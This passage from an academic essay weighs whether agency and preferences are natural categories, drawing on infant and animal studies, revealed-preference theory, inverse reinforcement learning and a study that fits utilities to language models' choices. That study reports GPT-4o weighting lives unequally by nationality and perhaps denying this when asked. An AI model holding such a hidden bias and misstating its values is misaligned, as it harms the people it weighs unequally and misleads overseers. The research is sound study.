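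*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that a market can be hard to exploit even if it has no single ranking of outcomes, because trades happen only when everyone involved agrees. Its behaviour also depends on an internal state, namely who owns what. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) partly reverses this conclusion. Suppose Ann would block a change that helps Ben a lot and hurts her a little, and Ben would block a change that does the reverse. If the two changes are equally likely to come up, both people can expect to gain by agreeing in advance to allow either one. With enough such contracts, the group moves towards a single set of preferences. Real markets lack many of these contracts, so we shouldn't assume that a market has one set of preferences merely because each of its members does.

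### One quantity or several

A concept can come in degrees and still be natural. Temperature does, and it is about as natural as a concept can be. So borderline cases of agency don't rule out its being natural, though some people infer that they do. Different kinds of thermometer agree on which of two baths is hotter, so if agency is also one quantity, the proposed scales should rank systems in roughly the same order.

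The table applies three of them. Some entries extend a definition to cases that its proponents don't discuss.

| System | Reach of goals (Levin) | Self-maintenance (Bourrat and Barron) | Internal control (Babcock and McShea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room, for hours | Fails | Little |
| Hurricane | None | Fails | Some |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Micrometres, for seconds | Passes | Some |
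| Bacterium with no gradient | The same | Passes, until it starves | More |
| Dung beetle | Metres, for minutes | Passes | More still |
| Person | The planet, beyond a lifetime | Passes | Most |
| Market | Worldwide, if it has goals | Unclear | Considerable, if prices direct traders |

No column reverses the order of bacterium, beetle and person, although Ross's approach would put the beetle ahead of the person. The thermostat ranks above the bacterium on the reach of its goals, if we take the definition literally, but below it on the other two scales. The hurricane has no goals but has some internal control.

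The scales could rank organisms in the same order and still measure different things. Height and weight both rank a mouse below a dog and a dog below an elephant, but a large balloon can be taller than a dog and weigh less. Evolution has tended to increase several abilities together in animals with complex brains, whereas a machine or a weather system can have one of those abilities without the others.

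The bacterium gives more direct evidence, because we can change its surroundings without changing the cell. If we remove the sugar gradient, the cell's internal control rises, according to Babcock and McShea. But MacDermott and colleagues' score for its goal-directedness towards sugar falls to zero, because nothing the cell does now affects how much sugar it reaches. Since the two measures move in opposite directions, they can't both be measuring agency. Kagan and colleagues suggest that systems driven to explore many kinds of action have more agency than systems that pursue a fixed reward. This creates a similar conflict, because a score for fit to a goal would often rank the reward-pursuing systems higher.

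Agency therefore looks more like a cluster of several quantities than a single quantity like temperature. Among living things the cluster may still be natural in Boyd's sense, because a shared evolutionary history helps keep the quantities correlated. That history gives us no reason to expect them to be correlated in thermostats, markets or AI systems, so anyone who ranks these by "agency" has to choose which quantities to use.

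## Weighing the evidence from infants and animals

People can usually tell, without needing a definition, that a cat chasing a leaf is an agent and that the leaf blowing about is not. If infants and other animals make the same distinction before anyone teaches them to, the category may come from the world rather than from human language or theory.

### Moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

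They then told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked about them. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for safety. The women agreed much less about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 saw a bully who needed no reason, and one saw a mother punishing her children for coming home late. Like Dennett's Brown and Jones, these viewers agreed that they were watching agents but disagreed about what the agents wanted.

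Only the first group's responses are good evidence that people see agents without prompting, because a question such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" assumes that the triangle is a person. The viewers' mistake was also a small one, since an agent did cause the movements, though it was the person who moved the cardboard shapes between frames and not the triangle.

### Goals in the first year

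Infants can't describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long infants look at it. The psychologists repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then change something. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, but also at events that merely appear new. A good test therefore makes the expected event the one that appears new.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), one-year-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the rectangle was removed, they looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large one. The jump was more familiar, so novelty can't explain the result. Infants who had first seen the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way showed no such difference. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins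 of mentalistic action explanations*, report that nine-month-olds also expect the straight path.

The infants expected the circle to change its route once a shorter one became available. This expectation is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

Amanda Woodward (1998) had nine-month-olds watch a real person reach for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other toy than when the person reached to the new place for the original one. They apparently saw the reach as directed at a toy rather than a place. The pattern disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead. Six-month-olds also showed the pattern for a human hand but not for a mechanical claw, and five-month-olds showed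 a weaker version.

Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants can infer the goals of reaches they can't yet perform. This suggests that they don't understand grasping only because they have started to grasp things themselves.

### A concept or a few cues

These results have two main explanations. Infants may have a fairly rich concept of something that pursues goals, or they may respond to a few features that usually accompany agents, such as eyes, self-propelled movement and prompt reactions to what others do.

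Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested two of these features on 83 one-year-olds. Each infant spent a minute facing either an adult stranger or a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. The object had a face for only some of the infants. For some, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but at times unrelated to their behaviour. The person or object then turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers counted the infant's looks to that side and subtracted the looks to the other.

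| What turned | Average difference in looks |
|---|---|
| Responsive person | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

The last figure did not differ significantly from zero, and the others were all clearly above it. Either feature was enough by itself, and having both added little. Infants followed the person's gaze no more than they followed the gaze of the furry object that had a face and responded to them, so they did not seem to rely on a category of "person". Adults who saw the object explained its turns in terms of wanting or looking in the same three conditions in which infants followed it.

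Johnson and colleagues think the infants were responding to the abstract quality of having intentions, because a face and a well-timed beep are nothing alike. But the two could also trigger the same response separately. Beier and Carey (2013) found evidence that infants use one mechanism when something responds to them and another when they watch two other things respond to each other.

Self-propelled movement is a less reliable cue of agency than many theories assumed. Infants didn't follow the faceless, unresponsive object even though it moved and beeped without anyone touching it. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several experiments in which self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute goals. Infants do notice it, though. Five-month-olds were surprised when a box reversed direction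 if it had previously moved only when pushed, but not if it had moved by itself.

The barrier experiment is harder to explain by cues alone, because it tests what infants expect after the situation changes. Csibra and Gergely obtained a similar result even after removing every cue that the moving shape was alive or self-propelled. They propose that infants first explain actions by their outcomes, without attributing mental states. "The chicken crossed the road to get to the other side" is an explanation of this kind, while "the chicken crossed the road because it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. The first kind needs only an action, an outcome and the obstacles in between. Children need the second kind later, to understand people who pretend or act on false beliefs.

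This middle position fits the evidence best. A list of cues doesn't fully explain infants' expectations about efficient action, but infants could respond as they did in all of these experiments without thinking that a circle has desires.

### Chicks and monkeys

Even newborn babies have usually seen people before anyone can test them. Researchers can hatch chicks in darkness and keep them there until the test, as *When shapes are more than shapes* explains, so the chicks' first preferences can't come from visual experience. Elena Mascalzoni, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara (2010) showed such chicks an animation in which one object started moving by itself and bumped into another, which then moved off. The chicks preferred to approach the object that had started by itself. Both objects moved, so a preference for movement alone would not explain the choice.

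Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, attached points of light to the joints of animals and showed chicks only the moving lights. The chicks preferred patterns from living animals, but a cat's movements attracted them as much as a hen's. The preference probably serves to bring a chick near some animal, usually its mother, so that it can learn what she looks like. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, report a negative result for another proposed cue. Chicks can evidently detect animals by how they move, but these experiments don't test whether chicks attribute goals to them.

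Justin Wood and colleagues (2007) tested directly whether tamarins, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees respond to a person's goals. A person either grasped one of two containers that might hold food or let the back of a hand flop onto it. The animals tended to choose the container after a grasp but not after a flop. When the person touched a container with an elbow, the animals tended to choose it only if the person's hands were full. Like the jump over the rectangle, using an elbow makes sense only when the easier method is unavailable.

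The US Office of Research Integrity found in 2012 that the paper had misdescribed the macaque experiments. The researchers could identify only half the macaques individually, so they may have tested some animals more than once. Wood and one of his co-authors had already repeated those experiments with similar results. This makes the findings more credible, although a replication by an independent team would be better evidence.

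### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested whether infants prefer those who help others. Infants watched a character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between these two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If 12 infants chose at random, the chance that all of them would pick the helper is 1 in 4,096.

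Other researchers pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might just have liked the character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied with evidence that the climber's gaze mattered. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked up the hill, as if it wanted to reach the top.

A much larger test did not reproduce the original result. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories as part of ManyBabies, a project that repeats well-known infant experiments. They had usable data from 567 infants, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49 per cent of infants chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up the hill. Neither figure differed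 reliably from chance.

This is strong evidence against a large preference for helpers in the hill test, and it weakens the broader claim that infants evaluate others by how they treat third parties. It has little bearing on goal attribution, because the barrier and reaching experiments don't test whether infants prefer anyone, and an infant in the hill test could understand what the climber was trying to do without caring who helped.

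In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that infants treat help as evidence of a relationship between two individuals rather than of a generally helpful character. If so, an infant who sees one stranger help another has little reason to prefer the helper. Among other species, chimpanzees, orangutans and horses have preferred a generous person to a selfish one, but cats have not, according to *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*.

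### An over-sensitive detector

The psychologist Justin Barrett has proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", which makes us see agents where there are none and may help explain belief in gods and ghosts. The usual argument is evolutionary. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running from a harmless rustle and 100 by failing to run from a predator. The animal does best to run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101. At that level of risk, about 99 per cent of its flights will be unnecessary.

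The calculation is about when to run, though, and an animal can run without taking the rustle for an agent, just as people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. Experiments have also given the hypothesis little support. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk (2019) made people feel threatened, which should make an over-sensitive detector more sensitive, but the threat did not reliably make them detect more agents that weren't there. In a virtual forest designed by Marc Andersen and colleagues (2019), people who expected to meet other beings reported far more false sightings than people who didn't, while poor visibility had a much smaller effect. Many false sightings may therefore come from what people have learned to expect.

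The infant experiments are also evidence against the idea that infants have an agency detector that responds to almost anything. Infants ignored the direction of a noisy, moving, furry object unless it had a face or responded to them, and they did not treat a mechanical claw like a hand.

### From early detection to naturalness

The argument for naturalness is that infants, chicks and monkeys all pick out agents with little or no teaching, so agents must be a real category that any capable mind would discover. This argument is stronger if these species evolved the ability separately. Suppose a lineage is three times as likely to evolve an agent detector if agents are a natural category as if they are not. Two lineages that evolved one separately would raise the odds of naturalness by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If both inherited it from a common ancestor, the factor would be 3.

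Birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*). That is long enough for a shared ability to have evolved separately in each, but a useful ability could also have survived from their common ancestor. *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports that newborn infants, chicks and tortoises all attend more to face-like patterns. Tortoises don't look after their young, so a hatchling has no parent to find. The preference may therefore be older than parental care and inherited by all three from a common ancestor, in which case the three species provide something closer to one independent piece of evidence than three.

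Jumping spiders provide more independent evidence, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and their eyes evolved along a different path. Massimo De Agrò and colleagues (2021) found that these spiders can distinguish the moving points of light on a walking animal from points that move at random. The spiders turned towards the random points, perhaps to inspect something they could not identify. This is good evidence that animal movement is a natural category, but it is a much narrower category than agency, which can also include things that don't walk, such as companies.

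A built-in detector is also evidence only of what was useful to an animal's ancestors. Domestic cats cannot taste sugar, probably because their ancestors ate meat and gained nothing from detecting it, but sugar is as real for cats as for dogs, which can taste it. Chicks approach something that moves like a cat because whatever moved like an animal near a newly hatched chick was usually its mother. This response helps chicks find their mother, but it would be a poor guide to which animals they should trust.

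The evidence that goal attribution is natural is better than the evidence that the cues are, because efficiency is a relation between behaviour, outcome and obstacles that does not depend on having a face or legs. But this evidence comes only from humans and their fairly close relatives. It also concerns clear cases, in which something takes a short path to a visible object, and the experiments do not address whether a thermostat or a market has goals.

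### Machines on the same tasks

Artificial learners could provide more independent evidence, because they share no ancestors with us. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts infant experiments for machines. A program watches several short animations of a simple shape moving around a grid and then sees a new one. The benchmark scores the program on whether it rates an unexpected outcome, such as the shape taking a detour when nothing is in the way, as more surprising than an expected one.

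Gala Stojnić and colleagues (2023) gave the tasks to 11-month-olds and several neural networks. The infants expected the shapes to move towards particular objects rather than places, and to move efficiently. The networks did not match the infants.

Other programs have done much better. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2022) scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks with a program that assumes from the start that shapes have goals and plan how to reach them. Their result shows that this concept is sufficient for the tasks, but it can't show that a learner would discover it. Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas Bulling (2024) built fewer assumptions into their neural network, which represents each scene as objects and the relations between them. It set new records on three of the five tasks.

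That network's success is better evidence for convergence, because nobody gave it a ready-made model of goals. But the program that generated its training videos was designed to give the shapes goals, so every scene contained a simple goal for it to find. A large language model that passed would be even weaker evidence, because it learned from text in which people often explain each other's behaviour by what they want. A more independent test would train a learner on recordings of animals, machines and weather, without human descriptions. It would then check whether the learner used the same internal variable to predict the movements of a hunting spider and a person reaching for a cup, but not those of a rolling stone.

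## Attributing preferences from choices or from mental states

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists in economics hold that it is a pattern in choices, so preferring apples to pears just means taking apples when pears are also available. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps to explain those choices. A machine with complete information about everything a person would choose would therefore also have complete information about their preferences if the behaviourists are right, but only evidence about them if the mentalists are right.

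### Preferences as patterns in choices

The economist Paul Samuelson began the behaviourist programme in 1938. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) explains that he wanted to remove utility from economics, mainly because economists thought nobody could measure it. He replaced it with a condition on choices, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks x when y is available, they should not pick y on another occasion when x is available. Later economists reintroduced utility by showing that people who meet a stronger version of this condition behave exactly as if they were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

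Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of the choice-based view in 2008. They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same predictions about choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that a theory's evidence is different from its subject matter. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how the people who used them lived. Physicists accept particles they can't observe directly because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept preferences and beliefs for the same reason. They describe a preference as a state that motivates action, whatever it is made of.

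Beck sets out two standard objections to behaviourism. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado, we learn little from the choice about whether Sam likes wasabi. The second is that behaviourism prevents preferences from explaining choices. If preferring vegetarian food is the same thing as choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the second objection by rejecting the assumption that a preference must cause a choice to explain it. On a unificationist view, a preference can explain a choice by fitting it into a pattern with many others.

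Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers the first objection by allowing beliefs into the description of the options. Sam's choice can then be described as choosing "what looks like avocado", and the preference is still a pattern in choices among options described in this way. Thoma would include a feature whenever the person's belief about whether it is present would change the choice. Beck objects that these are the features the person's preferences respond to. To find them, an economist has to investigate the person's motives, which behaviourists hoped to avoid.

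### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's values. His best-known example is a diner who declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two. In symbols, where C gives her choice from the options in brackets:

C(nothing, apple 1) = nothing

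C(nothing, apple 1, apple 2) = apple 1

She takes nothing rather than apple 1 in the first case and apple 1 rather than nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom. But her behaviour is sensible, because she likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) show how a theory based on choices can accommodate a person who declines the last apple but takes one when there are more. They add a list of the options that a social norm forbids in each situation, and require her choice to be at least as good as every permitted option. The norm forbids taking the last apple, so her only permitted option then is to take nothing, and doing so reveals no preference. When there are more apples, her choice reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing, which is consistent with her declining the last one.

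The method accepts any list of forbidden options that leaves at least one permitted. If we forbid everything except what she took on each occasion, any behaviour counts as rational. For the repair to work, information about the norm therefore has to come from something other than the choices it is supposed to explain, as Sen argued.

Mentalists would say that the diner wants an apple but also wants to be polite. Dietrich and List discuss a version in which she avoids the largest apple, and point out that we can't tell from her choices alone whether she is following a norm of politeness or seeking the other guests' esteem. We could ask her, or leave her alone with the last apple before the others arrive. If she only cares how she looks, she may eat it. A household robot would need to know her motive before deciding whether to save the apple for her.

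She makes another choice when left alone with the apple, so behaviourists can use that test too. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* denies that a sharp line separates the two positions. If a preference is whatever plays a certain role, as Dietrich and List suggest, claims about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. The dispute would then matter less in practice, provided that a complete list of inputs and outputs were enough to determine what someone wants.

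### Separating what people want from how they pursue it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what the person wants. They assume that we already know what the person would do in every situation. They then try to divide this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A division is possible whenever p(R) equals the observed behaviour.

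Every reward function passes this test with some planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Suppose, for example, that Mira always chooses tea over coffee. At least three accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Account of Mira | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes what she values most | Tea |
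| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes what she values least | Tea |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Tea |

A helpful machine acting on the first account would bring Mira tea. Acting on the second, anti-rational account, it would bring coffee to correct for her bad judgement. If the first account is true, bringing coffee gives her −1 instead of 1, the worst possible result. Further observations of her choices don't show which account is true. If she also chooses water over juice, the anti-rational account gives juice the higher value.

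Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple, because turning the first into the second takes very little code. We only have to reverse the sign of the reward and tell the planner to look for the lowest value. Preferring the simplest account therefore gives us little reason to reject the anti-rational one, even though it seems needlessly complicated to suppose that a woman reliably picks what she most dislikes.

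If each extra bit halves an account's probability, an account ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. But the anti-rational account could be the shorter one in a programming language with a built-in command for "find the smallest". Simplicity is therefore not a dependable reason to favour the rational account.

The account without goals is also never much longer than an account with them. Any program that describes Mira's wants and how she pursues them can also calculate what she will do, so we can keep only that output and call it a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of her wants would be considerably longer than the account without goals, because it has to specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A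 full account of human wants would have to specify how much of each offer was a mistake.

Mentalists might reply that the anti-rational account simply labels Mira's values backwards. If preferences are states that motivate action, whatever moves her towards tea is a preference for tea. This definition settles the sign of her preference, but it also makes it harder to describe people who smoke when they want to stop, and a helpful machine would need to recognise such mistakes.

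### What each escape route assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. The earliest methods assumed that people act optimally. Many later ones assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. For Mira, the usual formula is

P(tea) = exp(β × R(tea)) / [exp(β × R(tea)) + exp(β × R(coffee))],

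where β measures how reliably she pursues what she wants. If she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time, β multiplied by the difference in value is about 1. She might be fairly reliable and slightly prefer tea (β = 1, difference = 1), or very unreliable and strongly prefer it (β = 0.1, difference = 10). With β = −1, she prefers coffee. Researchers get an answer by assuming that β is positive and fixing its size.

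Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, which leads to wrong inferences about the preferences of people who make the same mistake repeatedly. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Their approach assumes that researchers have listed the right biases. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a method that learns from data how people turn goals into choices. One version needs some tasks where people's goals are already known, and another assumes that people are close to noisily rational. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some values from others, on the assumption that human values have a rational structure. For example, if someone values health, a machine might infer that they value exercise as a means to it.

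Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative because no amount of observation can establish them. They note that people often agree about what others want and when they are behaving irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. The agreement has limits, since a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

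The results are much more encouraging when the planner is known. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that, in this case, a noisily rational agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which option is best. For example, someone who accepts a badly paid apprenticeship may enjoy the work or want the career it leads to. We can find out which by seeing whether they would still accept it if it didn't lead to that career.

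These guarantees depend heavily on getting the planner right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2024) proves that even a mild error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. A machine could therefore observe people in many environments and become confident of the wrong reward. Better data can resolve the ambiguity about the apprentice, but not about whether Mira is rational.

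### The rational self underneath the mistakes

Economists who want to help people despite their biases often assume that everyone has a consistent set of preferences underneath. They try to correct for the biases and satisfy the preferences that remain. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

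Their argument uses a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. A customer with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control may still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front and more like fruit when the fruit is. Her choices would then depend on the layout even though she has made no error of fact or logic to correct.

Some mistakes are easy to identify without assuming an inner rational agent. Sam would presumably put down the spoon on learning that it held wasabi. The criticism applies when someone knows the facts, reasons well and still wants different things in different settings. A machine designed to find one consistent ranking in such a person would create part of that ranking itself.

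In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people estimate their own values much as they estimate facts about the world, using feelings of reward as evidence. A student may expect to love practising law, find it miserable and conclude that she had been wrong about what she valued. She might discount the pleasure of a drug because she knows the drug would produce it regardless of what she values.

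This account makes sense of the common experience of discovering what one wants, which is hard to describe if preferences are just choices. It also gives a machine more evidence, since Mira's enjoyment of tea counts against the anti-rational account. But the machine still has to identify enjoyment and assume that it is evidence of value. In a later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Questions about Harry Potter have right and wrong answers even though he doesn't exist, and people may likewise estimate their values even though the estimates don't describe any one thing in the brain.

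Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong starting point. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and a ranking of outcomes leaves much of this out. The diner's ranking, for example, would omit her reason for leaving the last apple. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

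This proposal avoids having to extract a complete utility function from each person. It still requires attributing some mental states, because anyone running the negotiation must work out what the participants mean and whether they really agree. Somebody must also decide who takes part.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models are a good test of the behaviourist account because they make thousands of choices on request, and many people doubt that they want anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the answers according to the formula

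P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as the models became larger. One measure of inconsistency is how often a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, but the largest models' choices produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. These models also picked their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

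A behaviourist who counts these answers as choices should conclude that the larger models have preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add evidence that mentalists would want. They trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and in larger models these did nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to its answers. This shows that the information is in the model. To show that it motivates the choices, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed as predicted.

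Another part of the same study complicates the behaviourist conclusion. The researchers had one language model play more than 30 politicians and party averages, and obtained a set of utilities for each. If having preferences is just choosing consistently, the model has different preferences when it plays a socialist than when it plays a conservative. A behaviourist can include the role in the description of the circumstances, as Thoma includes beliefs, but we would then know how the model behaves in each role without knowing which preferences, if any, are its own.

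Inferring a model's preferences from its choices requires an assumption about what the model could care about. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent, although its choices were completely predictable. The researchers reasonably assumed that a model could not care about an option's position on the page, but they could not have established this from its answers alone.

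*Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural preferences varied considerably with the format of the questions. In a follow-up to the comparison of lives, GPT-4o's apparent preferences between countries largely disappeared when it could say it was indifferent. But Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) ranked models' values from their choices in moral dilemmas, and found that the rankings helped predict risky behaviour on a separate test. These results, which concern models from 2025 or earlier, suggest that some fitted utilities describe stable dispositions while others depend on how the questions are asked, so each needs testing in more than one format.

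### Monday's coffee and Friday's tea

Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. If her preference is a natural latent, redundancy requires each day's record alone to be enough to determine it. We can check this without deciding whether her self on one day should have authority over her self on the other.

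If the preference is just for coffee or for tea, it fails, because Monday's choice points to coffee and Friday's to tea. A better candidate is a rule for what she drinks on calm days and what she drinks before meetings. There are four such rules, so if they are equally likely, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Monday's choice reveals what she drinks when calm, and Friday's reveals what she drinks before a meeting. Either choice alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the rule fails too.

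It would pass if both days included a calm morning and an afternoon meeting, because either day's record would then reveal the whole rule. Mediation would also hold, as long as nothing else, such as a week-long coffee shortage, connected the two days' choices. She might instead reveal the rule on Monday by saying that she always switches to tea before meetings. Accepting evidence other than choices is useful in practice because one honest answer can reveal what she would do in situations that haven't come up.

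The relevant evidence may also be spread across her mind. *Ah Motiva 2* argues that a human value is made up of many habits, memories and skills. Part of a friendship, for instance, is a tendency to notice the friend in the street, which can revive the friendship if it has lapsed. Many parts of the mind would then carry some information about the value, but redundancy would still fail if no single part carried all of it.

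Each day's record can determine her rule completely without determining what she wants. A woman who likes coffee on calm days and pursues what she likes would leave the same records as one who dislikes it and pursues what she dislikes. If an observer considers these two accounts equally likely, seeing both records still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which account is true. The rule can therefore be a natural latent of her choices while the preference behind it is not. To resolve the uncertainty, the observer needs other evidence, such as her expression as she drinks, and an assumption about how that evidence relates to what she wants.

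## Choosing whose preferences count within one person

Suppose Nora values £A due in D days at A/(1 + D). She can have £50 today or £100 in three days. The £50 is worth 50 to her and the £100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so she takes the £50. Ten days earlier, the £50 would have been worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 would have been worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she would have chosen to wait. Her ranking reverses two days before the £50 is due, when both amounts are worth about 16.7.

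Nora learns nothing new during those ten days. If she discounted each day by the same proportion, her ranking would never reverse. At 10 per cent a day, for example, the £100 would be worth about 46 per cent more to her than the £50, however far off the two sums were. But in experiments, people and pigeons often discount in a way that is closer to Nora's.

A machine that manages Nora's money has to identify which ranking is hers. For that, we need to choose a preference-holder, the unit to which we attribute a preference. It could be Nora as a whole, Nora on a particular day, or some part of her mind.

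### Selves that follow one another

The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats a person as a series of selves who bargain with each other. Each day's self would like to take money now rather than wait for more, but it wants the later selves to wait. It can't order them to, but it can set a precedent by waiting itself.

Suppose Nora faces the same offer every day and believes that whatever she chooses today, she will also choose for the next fourteen days. She then compares fifteen payments of £50 with fifteen payments of £100 that each arrive three days later. By her formula, the smaller payments are worth 165.9 in total and the larger ones 166.2, so she waits for the larger ones. With only fourteen payments, she would take the £50. She would also take it if she decided that today was an exception, which may be why ex-smokers are so afraid of a single cigarette.

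The economist Thomas Schelling studied the tactics people use against their later selves, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach. He doubted that an outsider could always tell which self was the authentic one. In one of his cases, a woman asks her doctor before labour to withhold anaesthetic, then demands it during labour. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported that women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia before labour, wanted it during active labour, when they were in pain, and preferred avoiding it again a month after the birth.

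Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) modelled a person as a "planner" who cares about the person's whole life and a series of "doers" who each care only about the present. The planner can make the doers feel guilty about spending or put savings out of their reach, much as a firm's owner might control employees with incentives and rules. The model seems to favour the planner, but it only assumes that the planner has this wider concern and doesn't show that the concern deserves authority. Some people plan so strictly that they never enjoy their savings, and in those cases the doers' preferences may deserve more weight than the planner's.

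### The self that feels and the self that remembers

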